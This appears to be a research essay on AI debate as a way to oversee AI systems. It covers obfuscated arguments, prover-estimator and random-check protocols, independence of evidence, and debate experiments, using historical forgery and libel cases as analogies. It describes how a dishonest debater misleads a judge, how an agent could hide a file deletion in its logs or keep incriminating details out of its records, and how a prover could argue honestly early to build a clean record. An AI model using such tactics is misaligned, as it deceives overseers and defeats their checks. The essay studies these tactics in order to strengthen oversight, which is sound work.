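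Piltdown Man shows how long faked evidence can go undetected. In December 1912 Charles Dawson, an English solicitor and amateur collector, and Arthur Smith Woodward of London's Natural History Museum presented pieces of a humanlike skull and an apelike jaw from a gravel pit in Sussex. Flint tools and fossil animal teeth from the same gravel suggested that the creature was very old.

Some experts suspected that a human skull and an ape's jaw had ended up in the same pit by chance. Then Dawson reported similar fragments from a second site nearby, and several doubters changed their minds. They reasoned sensibly that the same coincidence was very unlikely to happen twice, but they assumed that the two finds were independent, when Dawson was the source of both.

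In 1953 Joseph Weiner, Kenneth Oakley and Wilfrid Le Gros Clark showed that somebody had stained the Piltdown bones to make them look ancient and filed down the teeth. Buried bone slowly absorbs fluorine from groundwater, and the jaw contained too little to be as old as it looked. In 2016 Isabelle De Groote and colleagues reported that teeth from the two sites probably came from a single orangutan. They concluded that there was one forger, most likely Charles Dawson.

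The fraud lasted 41 years partly because the museum guarded the original bones, so most outside researchers worked from casts, which don't reveal stains. Many scientists also expected an early human to have a large brain and an apelike jaw, so the find seemed plausible. But the forger couldn't plant matching fossils on other continents. Discoveries in South Africa and China pointed to ancestors with smaller brains and more humanlike teeth, and by the 1940s Piltdown Man was hard to fit into the human family tree.

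A debate judge may have only minutes to examine a trace, but will have help from an opponent who may know that the trace is fake and can suggest a test to expose it. In the Piltdown case, by contrast, nobody who knew the truth had any reason to reveal it. A liar can also call a genuine trace a forgery, so the accusation is weak evidence by itself, and the judge needs to be able to run the test.

### Records that one party made

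Sometimes one of the parties produced the evidence before the dispute began. Suppose a company wants to know whether its AI agent deleted a customer's file last night. The agent kept a log of its actions, which has an entry for reading the file but none for deleting it.

An agent that hadn't deleted the file would write such a log perhaps 99% of the time. An agent that had deleted it and always covered up its mistakes would write the same log just as often, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If only one in five agents that deleted the file would hide it, the ratio in favor of innocence is 0.99 / 0.2, or about 5. The log's value as evidence depends on how honest the agent is, which is part of what the company is trying to find out.

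A digital signature can show that nobody altered the log after the agent wrote it, but not that the log was accurate. A status report and a summary by the same agent wouldn't add much, because they could be wrong for the same reason. A record that the agent couldn't write to, such as the storage system's list of deletions, would be better evidence.

The log would be much more informative if the agent had written in it that it deleted the file. An innocent agent would rarely write that, so the likelihood ratio in favor of guilt could be very high. People's records can also be stronger evidence when they incriminate their authors than when they clear them, which matters a great deal to historians who study crimes through the criminals' own paperwork.

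### Irving v Penguin Books and Lipstadt

In 2000 an English court had to weigh evidence of this kind. The American historian Deborah Lipstadt had written in *Denying the Holocaust* that the British author David Irving (not the Geoffrey Irving who co-wrote the debate proposal) distorted evidence to exonerate Hitler. Irving sued Lipstadt and her publisher, Penguin, for libel, and English law required them to prove that the accusations were substantially true. Both sides agreed that the case was too complicated for a jury (Salon, 2000), so a judge, Charles Gray, decided it alone.

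Gray (2000), in *Irving v. Penguin Books Limited, Deborah E. Lipstadt*, stressed that it was for historians to decide what had happened in Nazi Germany, while the court had to judge how David Irving had treated the evidence. For Auschwitz, this meant asking whether a fair-minded historian would have serious cause to doubt that the Nazis had murdered hundreds of thousands of Jews there in gas chambers.

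The Nazis had blown up the crematoria in late 1944 and tried to destroy the camp's archives, but the papers of its construction office survived by accident. These papers contain few open references to gassing. One of the architects had testified that his superior told him to write "special action" instead. David Irving also pointed out that the camp's registers of deaths contain no references to gassing. But they covered only registered prisoners, and the guards sent people to the gas chambers on arrival without registering them. The registers would therefore look the same whether or not the gassings took place, and Gray gave the omission little weight.

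Other traces were harder to explain away. In late 1942 the architects had changed their plans for crematorium 2, replacing a slide for corpses with a staircase that living people could walk down. They also redrew the door of the underground morgue so that it opened outwards. A letter from March 1943 contained an urgent request for a gas-tight door with a spyhole. Survivors and camp officials had described the gassings, and their accounts largely agreed with one another and with the documents. A Polish forensic institute had found traces of cyanide in the ruins.

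Gray accepted many of David Irving's criticisms of individual pieces of evidence. The camp did use cyanide to fumigate clothes, some photographs were hard to interpret, and some witnesses were wrong about details. Witnesses would have shared a flaw if they had repeated one another's stories, but Gray found no evidence that they had and thought it an unlikely explanation for such similar accounts. The categories of evidence supported one another, and Gray concluded that no fair-minded historian would have serious cause to doubt the gassings.

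David Irving's alternative explanations accounted for some traces but not others. He suggested that the Nazis used the room to fumigate corpses and objects, but that would not require an undressing room or a spyhole. He also suggested that the redesigned building was an air-raid shelter, but it was about a mile and a half from the SS barracks, much too small for the prisoners, and not labeled a shelter anywhere in the plans. A debater defending a false answer can often find an innocent explanation for each trace, but finding one that covers them all is much harder.

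Chemical evidence first persuaded David Irving that there were no gas chambers at Auschwitz. In 1988 Fred Leuchter, a consultant on execution equipment, took samples from the ruins. A laboratory found far less cyanide in them than in a sample from a room where the camp deloused clothing, and Leuchter inferred that nobody had been gassed there. But he had assumed that killing people takes more cyanide than delousing clothes, when it takes far less. The cyanide would also have stayed very close to the surface of the walls, so crushing thick samples diluted it. A judge who could confirm only that the laboratory's figures were genuine might have found them convincing. Gray had expert witnesses to explain what was wrong with the inference, and Irving accepted in cross-examination that Leuchter's report was fundamentally flawed.

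David Irving also alleged in court that a letter from the construction office was a fake, pointing to oddities in its format. The letter put the capacity of the camp's ovens at 4,756 corpses a day, far more than deaths from disease could have required. Gray accepted an expert's argument that it was probably genuine. Copies existed in two separate archives, and a forger would have had little reason to give a figure lower than those the Soviets and Poles published after the war.

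David Irving was less suspicious of a document that suited him, a supposed official order saying that deaths from the Allied bombing of Dresden might reach 250,000. He had called it spurious in 1963, before seeing a copy, and an archivist had warned him that it was a forgery. He published it anyway without expressing reservations. The genuine order gave a figure of 25,000.

### Errors that all lean one way

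To win, the defendants had to show that David Irving had misrepresented history deliberately. The judge, Charles Gray, noted that all historians make mistakes. But honest mistakes would not consistently favor Hitler, and Gray had seen no case in which Irving had misstated the evidence in a way that made Hitler look worse.

If honest mistakes were independent and equally likely to help or harm Hitler's reputation, the chance that ten of them would all help it would be 1 in 1,024. A writer who was slanting the evidence would produce this pattern nearly every time, so the likelihood ratio would be about 1,000. The actual ratio is lower because the mistakes may not be independent. A single sincere misconception or wishful thinking can produce several errors in the same direction. The pattern is therefore stronger evidence of bias than of lying. Gray considered it along with how glaring some of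 the errors were, David Irving's weak explanations for them, his double standard about documents and his political views, and found that most of the falsification was deliberate.

This test would need some adjustment for AI debate. Even an honest debater's mistakes may tend to favor the side it has to argue for, so it would make more sense to compare how many false statements each debater makes. The direction of errors could be more revealing in an AI agent's reports about its own work, if nearly all the mistakes make the work look better than it was.

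### What the court had

Gray had far more material to judge from than the judge in a typical AI debate. The defense's five expert witnesses submitted more than 2,000 pages of reports. According to the Irving Trial Archive's *Irving v Penguin Books & Lipstadt*, David Irving spent 32 days in court. Under cross-examination he conceded several major points, although he later tried to retract some of them.

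The trial doesn't show how much of the defendants' success came from being right. Measuring the advantage of arguing honestly would require two equally able sides, but David Irving represented himself against a team of lawyers and experts. Gray also admitted that he had assumed before the trial that the evidence for the gas chambers was compelling, though he tried to set this assumption aside.

The court's best protection against selective evidence was disclosure. *Irving V. Lipstadt*, an encyclopedia entry on the case, explains that David Irving had to hand over his diaries, speeches and private papers. The defendants could then look for what he had omitted. For example, he testified that he had left a 1991 rally in Germany, attended by neo-Nazis, soon after speaking in the early afternoon, but he had written in his diary that he left at five.

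An AI agent's developer could similarly give an opposing debater the agent's complete records, including files that the agent would never choose to quote. This might work less well than it did with David Irving's diaries. Irving presumably didn't write them with a hostile reader in mind, but an agent that expects its opponent to read all its records has a reason to keep incriminating details out of them.

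## How debate protocols turn independent evidence into an honest advantage

A judge can settle a large dispute by checking one small fact if one of the debaters knows which fact to challenge. Often neither does, and an honest debater may be sure that the opponent's argument contains a mistake without knowing where it is. The methods theorists have found for such cases let the honest side win only if the argument for the truth still holds despite some errors. The main known way to build such an argument is from independent evidence.

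### Recursive debate

In recursive debate, one debater defends a claim by splitting it into subclaims. The opponent disputes one, the debater splits that one in turn, and they continue until they reach something the judge can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that has written a large change to a program. A second system says that one function returns the wrong value. The first system traces through the function, the second disputes a step that uses a software library, and they end up arguing about which version of the library the program uses. The judge can look that up without reading the rest of the code.

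Judging a debate takes little of the judge's time if the opponent can always find the error. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a computation with a million elementary steps, the judge needs to read only about 23 bits. One debater writes out the result of every step, and the other points to a step that doesn't follow. Identifying that step takes 20 bits, and reading its two inputs and its output takes three more. Like the original debate proposal, this result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and can therefore find any error.

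### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes described obfuscated arguments, a problem that can arise when debaters have limited abilities. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into many hard subclaims, so that at least one must be false but neither debater can work out which. Barnes and colleagues had run into such arguments in debates between people about physics problems.

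The standard illustration uses a number hundreds of digits long that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Nobody has published a fast way to find them on an ordinary computer.

Alice claims that a very large number is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor no larger than its square root, so Alice divides the numbers up to the square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten subclaims is false. Bob knows this but can only guess which one. Whichever range Bob picks, Alice divides it into ten more. After six rounds, the chance that Bob has picked the range with a factor every time is about one in a million, and the ranges are still far too large to search.

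Bob could tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a liar can say the same about a long argument that is correct. Checking individual steps would rarely show the judge which case it is, because nearly every step is fine in both.

Obfuscation works because a single hidden error is enough to ruin the conclusion. Suppose an argument has 100 necessary steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right. The whole argument has only a 37% chance of being right. Suppose instead that a conclusion rests on 101 independent pieces of evidence, each of which points the right way only 80% of the time. The chance that most of them point the wrong way is less than one in a billion. To make a false conclusion look well supported, a liar would have to misrepresent dozens of pieces of evidence, which is much easier to detect than a single lie.

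Real arguments usually mix the two structures, because each line of evidence is itself a chain that depends on all of its assumptions.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a protocol in which Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator, whose only job is to state probabilities. It goes like this:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob says how likely "yes" is. Alice receives a small payment, which is larger on average the more Bob agrees with Alice's answer.
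2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too low, too high or about right.
3. Alice splits the claim into subclaims.
4. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. These can depend on whether the earlier subclaims are true.
5. The rules compare Bob's earlier probability for the claim with what the new probabilities imply. If they differ in the direction Alice predicted, Alice gains the difference. If they differ in the other direction, Alice loses it.
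6. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to move 2 with that subclaim as the new claim.

In the last round, the judge's verdict replaces the subclaims. Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the stakes rise steeply with each round.

For example, suppose Bob gave a claim a 30% chance of being true, but his probabilities for the subclaims imply 90%. If Alice had said 30% was too low, she gains 0.6 times the stakes for that round.

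To see how this deals with obfuscation, suppose that Alice splits a false claim into 100 subclaims, one of which is false, and nobody knows which. Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true. Alice must then pick one and say whether Bob's estimate is too low or too high. If she says it is too low and the debate then settles whether the subclaim is true, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, for an average of zero. Saying it is too high does no better. Under these rules, being unable to find the flaw puts Alice at a disadvantage, not Bob.

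If Bob denies a true claim, an honest Alice can do better by repeatedly picking the subclaim on which he is furthest from the truth. Bob must eventually contradict either an earlier estimate or the judge. Because the stakes have been rising, Alice's gain in the round when he does outweighs any earlier losses.

The difference in expected reward between honest and dishonest provers serves as the honest advantage. It is small, on the order of 1/n for a question n bits long, so training on a 1,000-bit question would need roughly a thousand debates to detect it. By comparison, ordinary recursive debate, in which Bob guesses where to look, might need a million debates to catch one flaw in an argument with a million parts.

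### Why an honest prover needs stability

The same rules let a dishonest Bob attack a true claim if the argument for it is fragile. Suppose the claim follows from 100 true steps, all necessary. Bob first gives the claim a 5% chance of being true, then gives each step a 97% chance. These figures are consistent, since 0.97^100 is about 5%. Alice can challenge any step, but she gains little because Bob's probability for it is off by only 3 percentage points. If each step depends on 100 smaller ones, his probability for each of those can be off by only 0.03 percentage points.

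If the claim instead depends on a majority of 101 independent pieces of evidence, Bob can't divide the lie into such small errors. To lower the claim's probability to 5%, Bob would have to give each piece only about a 42% chance of supporting the claim. If they all support it, each of Bob's estimates is about 58 percentage points too low.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument (ε, ρ)-stable if changing the probability of every subclaim by less than ε changes the probability of the conclusion by less than ρ × ε. Their main theorem sets ρ to 1/2, so the conclusion's probability must change by less than ε/2. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) give the example that if Bob believes each subclaim with 90% probability, he should believe the main claim with, say, 95%.

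Suppose Bob assigns a probability of 90% to each of three true subclaims, so he is off by 10 points on each. If any two are enough to establish the conclusion, its probability is 97%, and his error shrinks to 3 points. If the conclusion needs all three, its probability is 73%, and his error grows to 27 points.

### Making an argument stable by voting

An argument that needs every step can still be stable if each step has enough evidence of its own. Suppose there are ten necessary steps. Alice offers several pieces of evidence for each step, rather than just one, and lets the majority decide. The table shows what happens if every piece supports the truth but Bob gives each only a 90% chance of doing so.

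| Independent pieces of evidence per step | Chance that a given step holds | Chance that all ten hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 35% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 75% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 92% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 97% |

When ε is 0.1 and ρ is 1/2, stability requires that the conclusion fall by at most 5 points. Seven pieces of evidence per step are enough to meet this limit, but five are not quite enough.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this in Theorem 8.3. They call a problem s-supported if every question the judge would have to answer in checking the full argument has s pieces of independent evidence behind it. The pieces are independent in the sense that each must have a close to 100% chance of giving the right answer, whatever the other pieces show. A lower chance, such as two thirds, would also be enough if Alice had more pieces to offer.

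The theorem is that an s-supported problem has a stable argument if s is large enough. The construction takes a majority vote at every level, following a method John von Neumann published in 1956 for building reliable machines out of unreliable parts. The amount of evidence needed grows exponentially with the number of levels. If each vote needs seven pieces, an argument with three levels needs 7^3 = 343 pieces for each basic question, and one with five levels needs 16,807. Even if a volcanic eruption left that many samples of ash, they wouldn't all be independent evidence.

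### When safety depends on independence

An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable and she knows the right answer to every subclaim. If Bob has somewhat more computing power than Alice, he can keep a dishonest Alice from benefiting, even when her argument is unstable and obfuscated. So if stable arguments are rare, debate will fail to reward many true answers, but it still won't reward false ones.

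This changes once Alice may settle questions by voting. The debate is then about which answer most of the evidence supports, and if the pieces share a flaw, that answer may be false. When the house is built from reused timber, Alice can truthfully report the dates of all ten beams, win every vote and still misdate the house by a century, and Bob has no lie to catch. Voting therefore makes independence necessary for safety as well as for usefulness.

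The protocol does not check for independence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that asking the judge questions cannot establish independence, which requires "additional causal structure or other knowledge." They leave open how to get this knowledge in general.

### Can historical science supply the missing knowledge?

Historical scientists have a lot of practice at learning how their evidence formed. They can trust the agreement among tree rings, lake sediments and corals because they know how each one forms. Critics of the Younger Dryas impact hypothesis used similar knowledge about wetlands to argue that several of the supposed impact markers were not independent.

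Debaters could argue about independence in this way too. Alice would have to explain how each piece of evidence came about and what might make it misleading. Bob would then try to name a single cause that could have made several of them misleading. This task should go to Bob because a judge can investigate one proposed cause, but nobody can check every possible cause to rule out a shared one. The drawback is that a version of the obfuscation problem returns, because Bob may be fairly sure that Alice's results agree too well but have no idea what they have in common.

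The comparison is also limited because historical scientists rarely establish that they have more than a handful of independent lines of evidence, and the theorem may require hundreds. Another difference is that they give stronger evidence more weight, while votes in the theorem count equally. Peter Ward's two ammonite searches would tie one to one in a vote, but the find in France was much stronger evidence than the failure in Spain.

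It also took researchers decades to learn how their dating methods go wrong, while a judge may have only an hour. This is less of a problem if judges can reuse what others have learned about how evidence fails, as archaeologists reuse a calibration curve. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* suggests auditing many past debates by the same prover to estimate how often its pieces of evidence fail together. However, a dishonest prover could argue honestly in early debates to build up a clean record.

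A more serious difficulty is that AI systems may produce much of the evidence themselves. Trees and corals are unrelated sources of evidence, but two copies of a model share weights, training data and often methods. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan to have AI agents do the research that shows whether the next AI system is safe. It argues that even if every result is correct up to its stated uncertainty, the overall assessment could be badly overconfident if researchers misjudge how the uncertainties are related. Debate may not work for this purpose, according to the paper, because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence. Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented AI debate, is a co-author.

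Using models from different companies doesn't necessarily help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how often AI judges make the same mistakes on RewardBench, a test in which they pick the better of two answers. Three leading models from three companies had an average error correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only about 1.4 independent judges. Ten weaker models, with a correlation of 0.18, were worth about 3.8. The stronger models made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes coincided more often.

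The judge is another source of shared error. If the same person evaluates all seven pieces of evidence for a claim and tends to believe good news, that bias may make all seven judgments wrong. Geologists can check a result by sending the sample to a second laboratory, but a second human judge may well have the same bias as the first.

So historical science shows what it looks like to know that pieces of evidence are independent. This seems most useful when a debate relies on a few kinds of well-understood evidence that the debaters didn't produce. It helps much less when the evidence is hundreds of reports written by copies of one model.

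### Checking a subclaim at random

Li, Xun and colleagues proposed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026). Alice splits the claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. Bob can object that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice loses if he is right. If he doesn't object, he picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues with that one until the judge can check it.

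Their example is an AI agent that claims one of the statistical assumptions in its completed social science project is justified. Everyone has agreed to accept this if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says 66 of them do. If the claim is false, no more than 49 really do, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 statements are lies. Checking one of the 66 at random finds a lie with probability at least 17/66, or just over 1/4. After 16 such checks, the chance of missing every lie is below 1%.

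Now suppose Alice says that only 50 of the papers support the claim. A single lie could then create a false majority. A random check might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it, and Bob would have to check all 50 papers to be certain. Bob may reject this kind of argument as too sensitive. This rule seems reasonable, since few people would trust a conclusion that one misread paper could reverse.

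Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with fractional block sensitivity, which they also write as ρ. They treat a limit on it as equivalent to the stability condition, but it is a different number from the ρ in (ε, ρ)-stability. Here ρ is at least 1, and if the conclusion is false, the best way of picking subclaims at random finds a lie with probability at least 1/ρ. This ρ is about 4 for two thirds of the papers, 50 for 50 papers out of 99, and equal to the number of steps for a chain in which every step is necessary.

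If the argument has d levels, a single run of the debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d, so Bob needs on the order of ρ^d runs. With three levels and ρ at 4, that probability is 1/64, and about 290 runs would catch a false answer 99% of the time. Checking everything would mean examining 99^3 subclaims, or nearly a million. But if Alice could use bare majorities of 50 at all three levels, a single run might have only a 1 in 125,000 chance of catching a false answer.

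Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and each basic question is different, then any method that is right 99% of the time must ask the judge at least 0.98 × ρ^d questions. The proof assumes that Bob and the judge can locate the flaw only by asking these questions. If Bob already had some insight into where Alice went wrong, he might need far fewer questions, as in the million-step computation that took only 23 bits to judge. No one yet knows whether a protocol can use such insight when the debaters' computing power is limited.

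The new protocol has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. It works for each individual question, not just on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy depends on how Alice plays, possibly in complicated ways.

Bob's random checks find lies with the same minimum probability whether or not Alice has coordinated them. The papers' independence still matters, because it is part of the reason for trusting a majority of them. If 60 papers rely on one faulty dataset and the judge doesn't know about the fault, the judge will approve every one of them that Bob picks. The set of papers also has to be fixed in advance, or Alice could choose which ones to count.

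Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims and then choose at random, without knowing which of Alice's statements are false. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) replace the two debaters with a single system that proves its answer. Their method works for some computations that still give the right result when a small fraction of the judge's answers are wrong. Li and colleagues describe that condition as a special case of their own. This suggests that the honest advantage comes more from having a robust argument to defend than from the rivalry between the debaters.

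### Arguments without independent evidence

Barnes was impressed by prover-estimator debate as a piece of theory but doubted that it should change many minds about obfuscated arguments. In comments under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes said the protocol doesn't solve the examples from 2020. A judge could always avoid being fooled by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated. The original problem was how to avoid being fooled without also rejecting honest arguments that look the same.

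Jacob Pfau, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), replied that many people who knew about obfuscation had not realized that its harm could be limited to preventing debate from establishing some true answers, and that the result should be significant news to them. Both points seem right. The protocol shows that obfuscation needn't lead a judge to reward false answers, but it doesn't show how many true answers debate can establish.

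Barnes also points out that the stability condition is strict, because it excludes any argument in which errors add up, such as a proof in which every step must be correct. Voting can fix this only if each step has independent support, which the steps of a proof often lack. The restriction may matter less for mathematics, where a computer can check a formal proof line by line, than for long chains of reasoning in ordinary language.

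Barnes allows that the debaters in the 2020 experiments may have used poor tactics, and could perhaps have built more stable arguments by relying more on independent lines of evidence. If so, obfuscation might be less of an obstacle than those experiments suggested.

In Pfau's example, it is hard to see what would count as independent evidence. The debaters argue about whether a textbook's proof of theorem X uses theorem Y, and they can see the proof but the judge can't. A dishonest debater can present a different proof of X that is also correct, so showing that a proof is correct doesn't settle the question. The debaters have to argue about which proof is more natural or clearer, which is a matter of mathematical taste.

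A historian could look for other traces in the book. If theorem Y first appears two chapters after X, for example, the author probably didn't use it to prove X. But Pfau means the question to stand in for research advice, such as whether Y would be a good way to approach a theorem that nobody has proved yet, so there are no traces of a proof to find.

Geoffrey Irving adds in the same discussion that the debaters need similar knowledge and abilities. If Alice is a much stronger model than Bob, Alice may be able to find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

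AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, which sets out research problems the institute would like others to work on, includes a section on independence of evidence. One open question is how to tell in practice whether pieces of evidence are independent, with engineering, mathematics and scientific research as suggested starting points. The other questions are which topics are likely to have s-supported problems and how to test this, whether a weaker kind of independence would be enough, and whether debate itself could settle disputes about independence.

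AISI also notes that most real arguments have at least one point where a mistake would ruin the whole argument, however good the other evidence is. For instance, a debater usually has to interpret the question before offering evidence. Someone who takes "what killed the dinosaurs?" to mean "how did the animals die?" could present excellent evidence about heat and cold and still answer the wrong question. One of the listed problems is to show that such weak points do less harm when debaters' mistakes are accidental than when they are deliberate.

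### From theory to training

A proof that debate rewards honesty doesn't guarantee that training will produce honest debaters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good enough Bob exists, but their method of constructing one requires the right answers, which nobody has when the questions are hard. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar strategy. The size of the Bob in the proof also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so that number has to stay small.

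In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried training models on prover-estimator debate. They used small Llama models, mostly with one billion parameters, and multiple-choice questions about long passages. The estimator learned from the difference between its probabilities and the verdicts of a stronger AI model, which stood in for the human judge. Reinforcement learning rewarded the prover for exposing the estimator's mistakes and for reaching correct answers.

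Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, the prover's average reward stayed near or below zero, and training barely changed the prover's behavior. In a sample debate from a model with three billion parameters, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly everything a probability close to 50%. A model with eight billion parameters did no better after four days of training.

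Guan and Hou describe this as a mismatch between incentives and optimization. Training may be unable to reach an equilibrium in which honesty is the best strategy, even if one exists. They call this failure structural rather than a matter of scale, but their experiment doesn't really support that. A prover that can't write a relevant subclaim hasn't responded to the incentives, and they acknowledge that small models and shallow debates probably contributed. They also didn't test obfuscated arguments. Their result is better evidence that these models were too weak for the task than that the protocol fails.

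Theory gives some support to the more general worry. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that earlier work mostly analyzed debaters who already know how the judge decides. They instead model debaters who have to learn this from the verdicts, and they construct cases in which opposing debaters never learn to give the right answers but cooperating debaters learn to do so after a fixed number of mistakes.

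Lechner and colleagues also find that learning from debate can be very sensitive to a judge's errors. In ordinary learning from labeled examples, a few wrong labels cause roughly that many extra mistakes in the long run. But in some debate problems, if debaters would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can lead to a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. A judge who is wrong only occasionally could therefore train debaters who are wrong much more often.

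## What experiments show when judges can check more or less evidence

In some debate experiments the judge could confirm every piece of evidence, and in others only a few quotations or nothing at all. Some of these experiments come close to studying circumstantial evidence, though none were designed to.

### Pixels from a hidden digit

In their 2018 paper proposing debate, Irving and colleagues reported a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that couldn't see the full picture. One debater named the true digit, the other named a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels, three each. The judge then picked whichever of the two digits fit the six pixels better, and it was right 89% of the time. With six random pixels and no debaters, it was right 59% of the time.

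A pixel works much like a trace. It is a real part of a picture the judge can't see, and a debater can choose which pixel to show but can't fake one. A single pixel rarely settles which digit the picture shows, but it may be more probable if the digit is a 7 than if it is a 0. This judge could weigh the pixels without help because it had learned from other pictures which pixels go with which digits.

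A search program played both debaters. Before each move it tested thousands of possible continuations on the judge, and it did this just as thoroughly when it was lying. Poor lying therefore can't explain why the honest side won so often, and the pixels must have been better evidence for the true claim than for the false one.

The jump from 59% to 89% overstates the benefit of debate, because the judge chose among ten digits when it saw random pixels but between only two in the debate. In another version of the debate, the judge could answer with any of the ten digits, and the liar won if the judge gave any wrong answer. The judge's accuracy was then 74%, which is a fairer comparison with 59%.

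The liar did better in this version because it could change its story as the pixels were revealed. A liar that has to name one false digit at the start needs every later pixel to fit that digit, including the three that the opponent picks. David Irving had similar trouble in court when explaining the redesigned crematorium.

Debaters lied most successfully when they claimed the digit was an 8 or a 9, for example by passing off a 5 as an 8. An 8 could have ink almost everywhere that a 5 does, so revealing the ink barely favors either digit. The blank spaces tell them apart, but the rules allowed debaters to reveal only pixels with ink, so the honest debater could not show the judge that a trace was missing.

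Irving and colleagues also varied the number of traces, in this case pixels, that the judge saw. Cutting the total from six to four lowered the judge's accuracy from 89% to 85%. When the liar could change its claim, accuracy fell more, from 74% to 60%.

### Quotations from a hidden story

Researchers then turned to people and written arguments. Most of the early studies used QuALITY, a set of hard reading-comprehension questions, mainly about science fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words.

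The first attempts to help judges by showing them arguments failed. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer and support it with up to three short extracts. The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the full story. They did better when they also had the extracts, but adding the arguments didn't help. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counterarguments and gave 16 selected judges five minutes for each decision, but the arguments still made no significant difference.

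In 2023, Michael and colleagues got a better result by hiding the story from the judges, who could read only what the debaters quoted, about 3.5% of the text in an average debate. Most of the debaters were members of New York University's debate team. In 2024, Khan and colleagues also hid the story but used AI debaters, and collected 953 verdicts from human judges in the final test.

| Experiment | What judges could see of the story | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy without debate |
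|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | All of it, for 90 seconds | 72% | 73% with extracts only, 68% with neither |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | All of it, for up to 5 minutes | 72% | 75% with extracts only |
| Michael and colleagues | Verified quotations | 84% | 74% with a consultant |
| Khan and colleagues | Verified quotations | 88% | 78% with a consultant, 60% with the question alone |

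The first row covers only half of the questions, those whose wrong answers had tempted both hurried and careful readers. The rows also differ in their judges, debaters and rules, so the table alone can't show that debate was useful because the story was hidden.

A larger study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), compared hidden and visible evidence more directly. It used AI debaters and weaker AI judges on nine kinds of task, with 128 questions each. On the three tasks with a hidden article, judges did better with a debate than with the question alone, but no better than judges who read the article. On the other tasks, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, nothing was hidden, and debate helped a little or not at all.

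The gain probably shrinks because much of the debaters' work in these experiments is finding the relevant sentences. A judge who can read the whole story can find them too, and also sees whatever the debaters left out. In the first study by Parrish and colleagues, extracts helped judges who didn't have time to read everything, which fits this explanation. Debate could therefore still be useful when all the evidence is available but there is far too much to read, as with an AI agent's complete logs.

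### What the quotations did

Khan and colleagues also tested debates in which the debaters could only quote, only argue, or do both. AI judges were most accurate when the debaters could only quote and least accurate when they could only argue. So the quotations favored the truth, and arguing gave the liar more room to explain them away.

This supports the idea that traces that judges can check help the honest side, but fiction is a favorable case because ordinary readers can usually interpret the quotations without help.

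In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges were less accurate with a consultant than with two debaters, even though consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round than both debaters together. A consultant defending the wrong answer picked quotations that suited that answer. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts in consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to quote that evidence.

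Honest debaters failed to present important evidence in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong. Khan and colleagues likewise found that the most common cause of error was a weak case for the right answer, usually because the debater had chosen poor quotations. So judges made some of the remaining errors because nobody showed them traces they could have checked.

Human consultants who argued alone for the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time, while human debaters defending the wrong answer won only 16% of the time. GPT-4, the AI debater that Michael and colleagues tried, was much less able to mislead judges than the humans were. When it argued alone, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time if it defended the right one. Debates between copies of GPT-4 led to verdicts no more accurate than those from its consultancies.

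Khan and colleagues got better results from similar models by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and using the one that another model rated most persuasive. Verdicts became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. This comparison probably overstates debate's advantage over consultancy, because the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, whichever answer the consultant was defending (Michael, 2024, *Empirical Progress on Debate*).

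In a later study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained the debaters and used a better-calibrated judge. Accuracy still rose as the debaters improved. They also compared debate with double consultancy, in which the judge reads separate cases for the two answers. With only one turn each, the two formats look identical to the judge because nobody replies. Models trained to debate still led to more accurate verdicts than models trained as consultants. Perhaps a debater who expects opposition learns to choose evidence that still looks good next to the other side's, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

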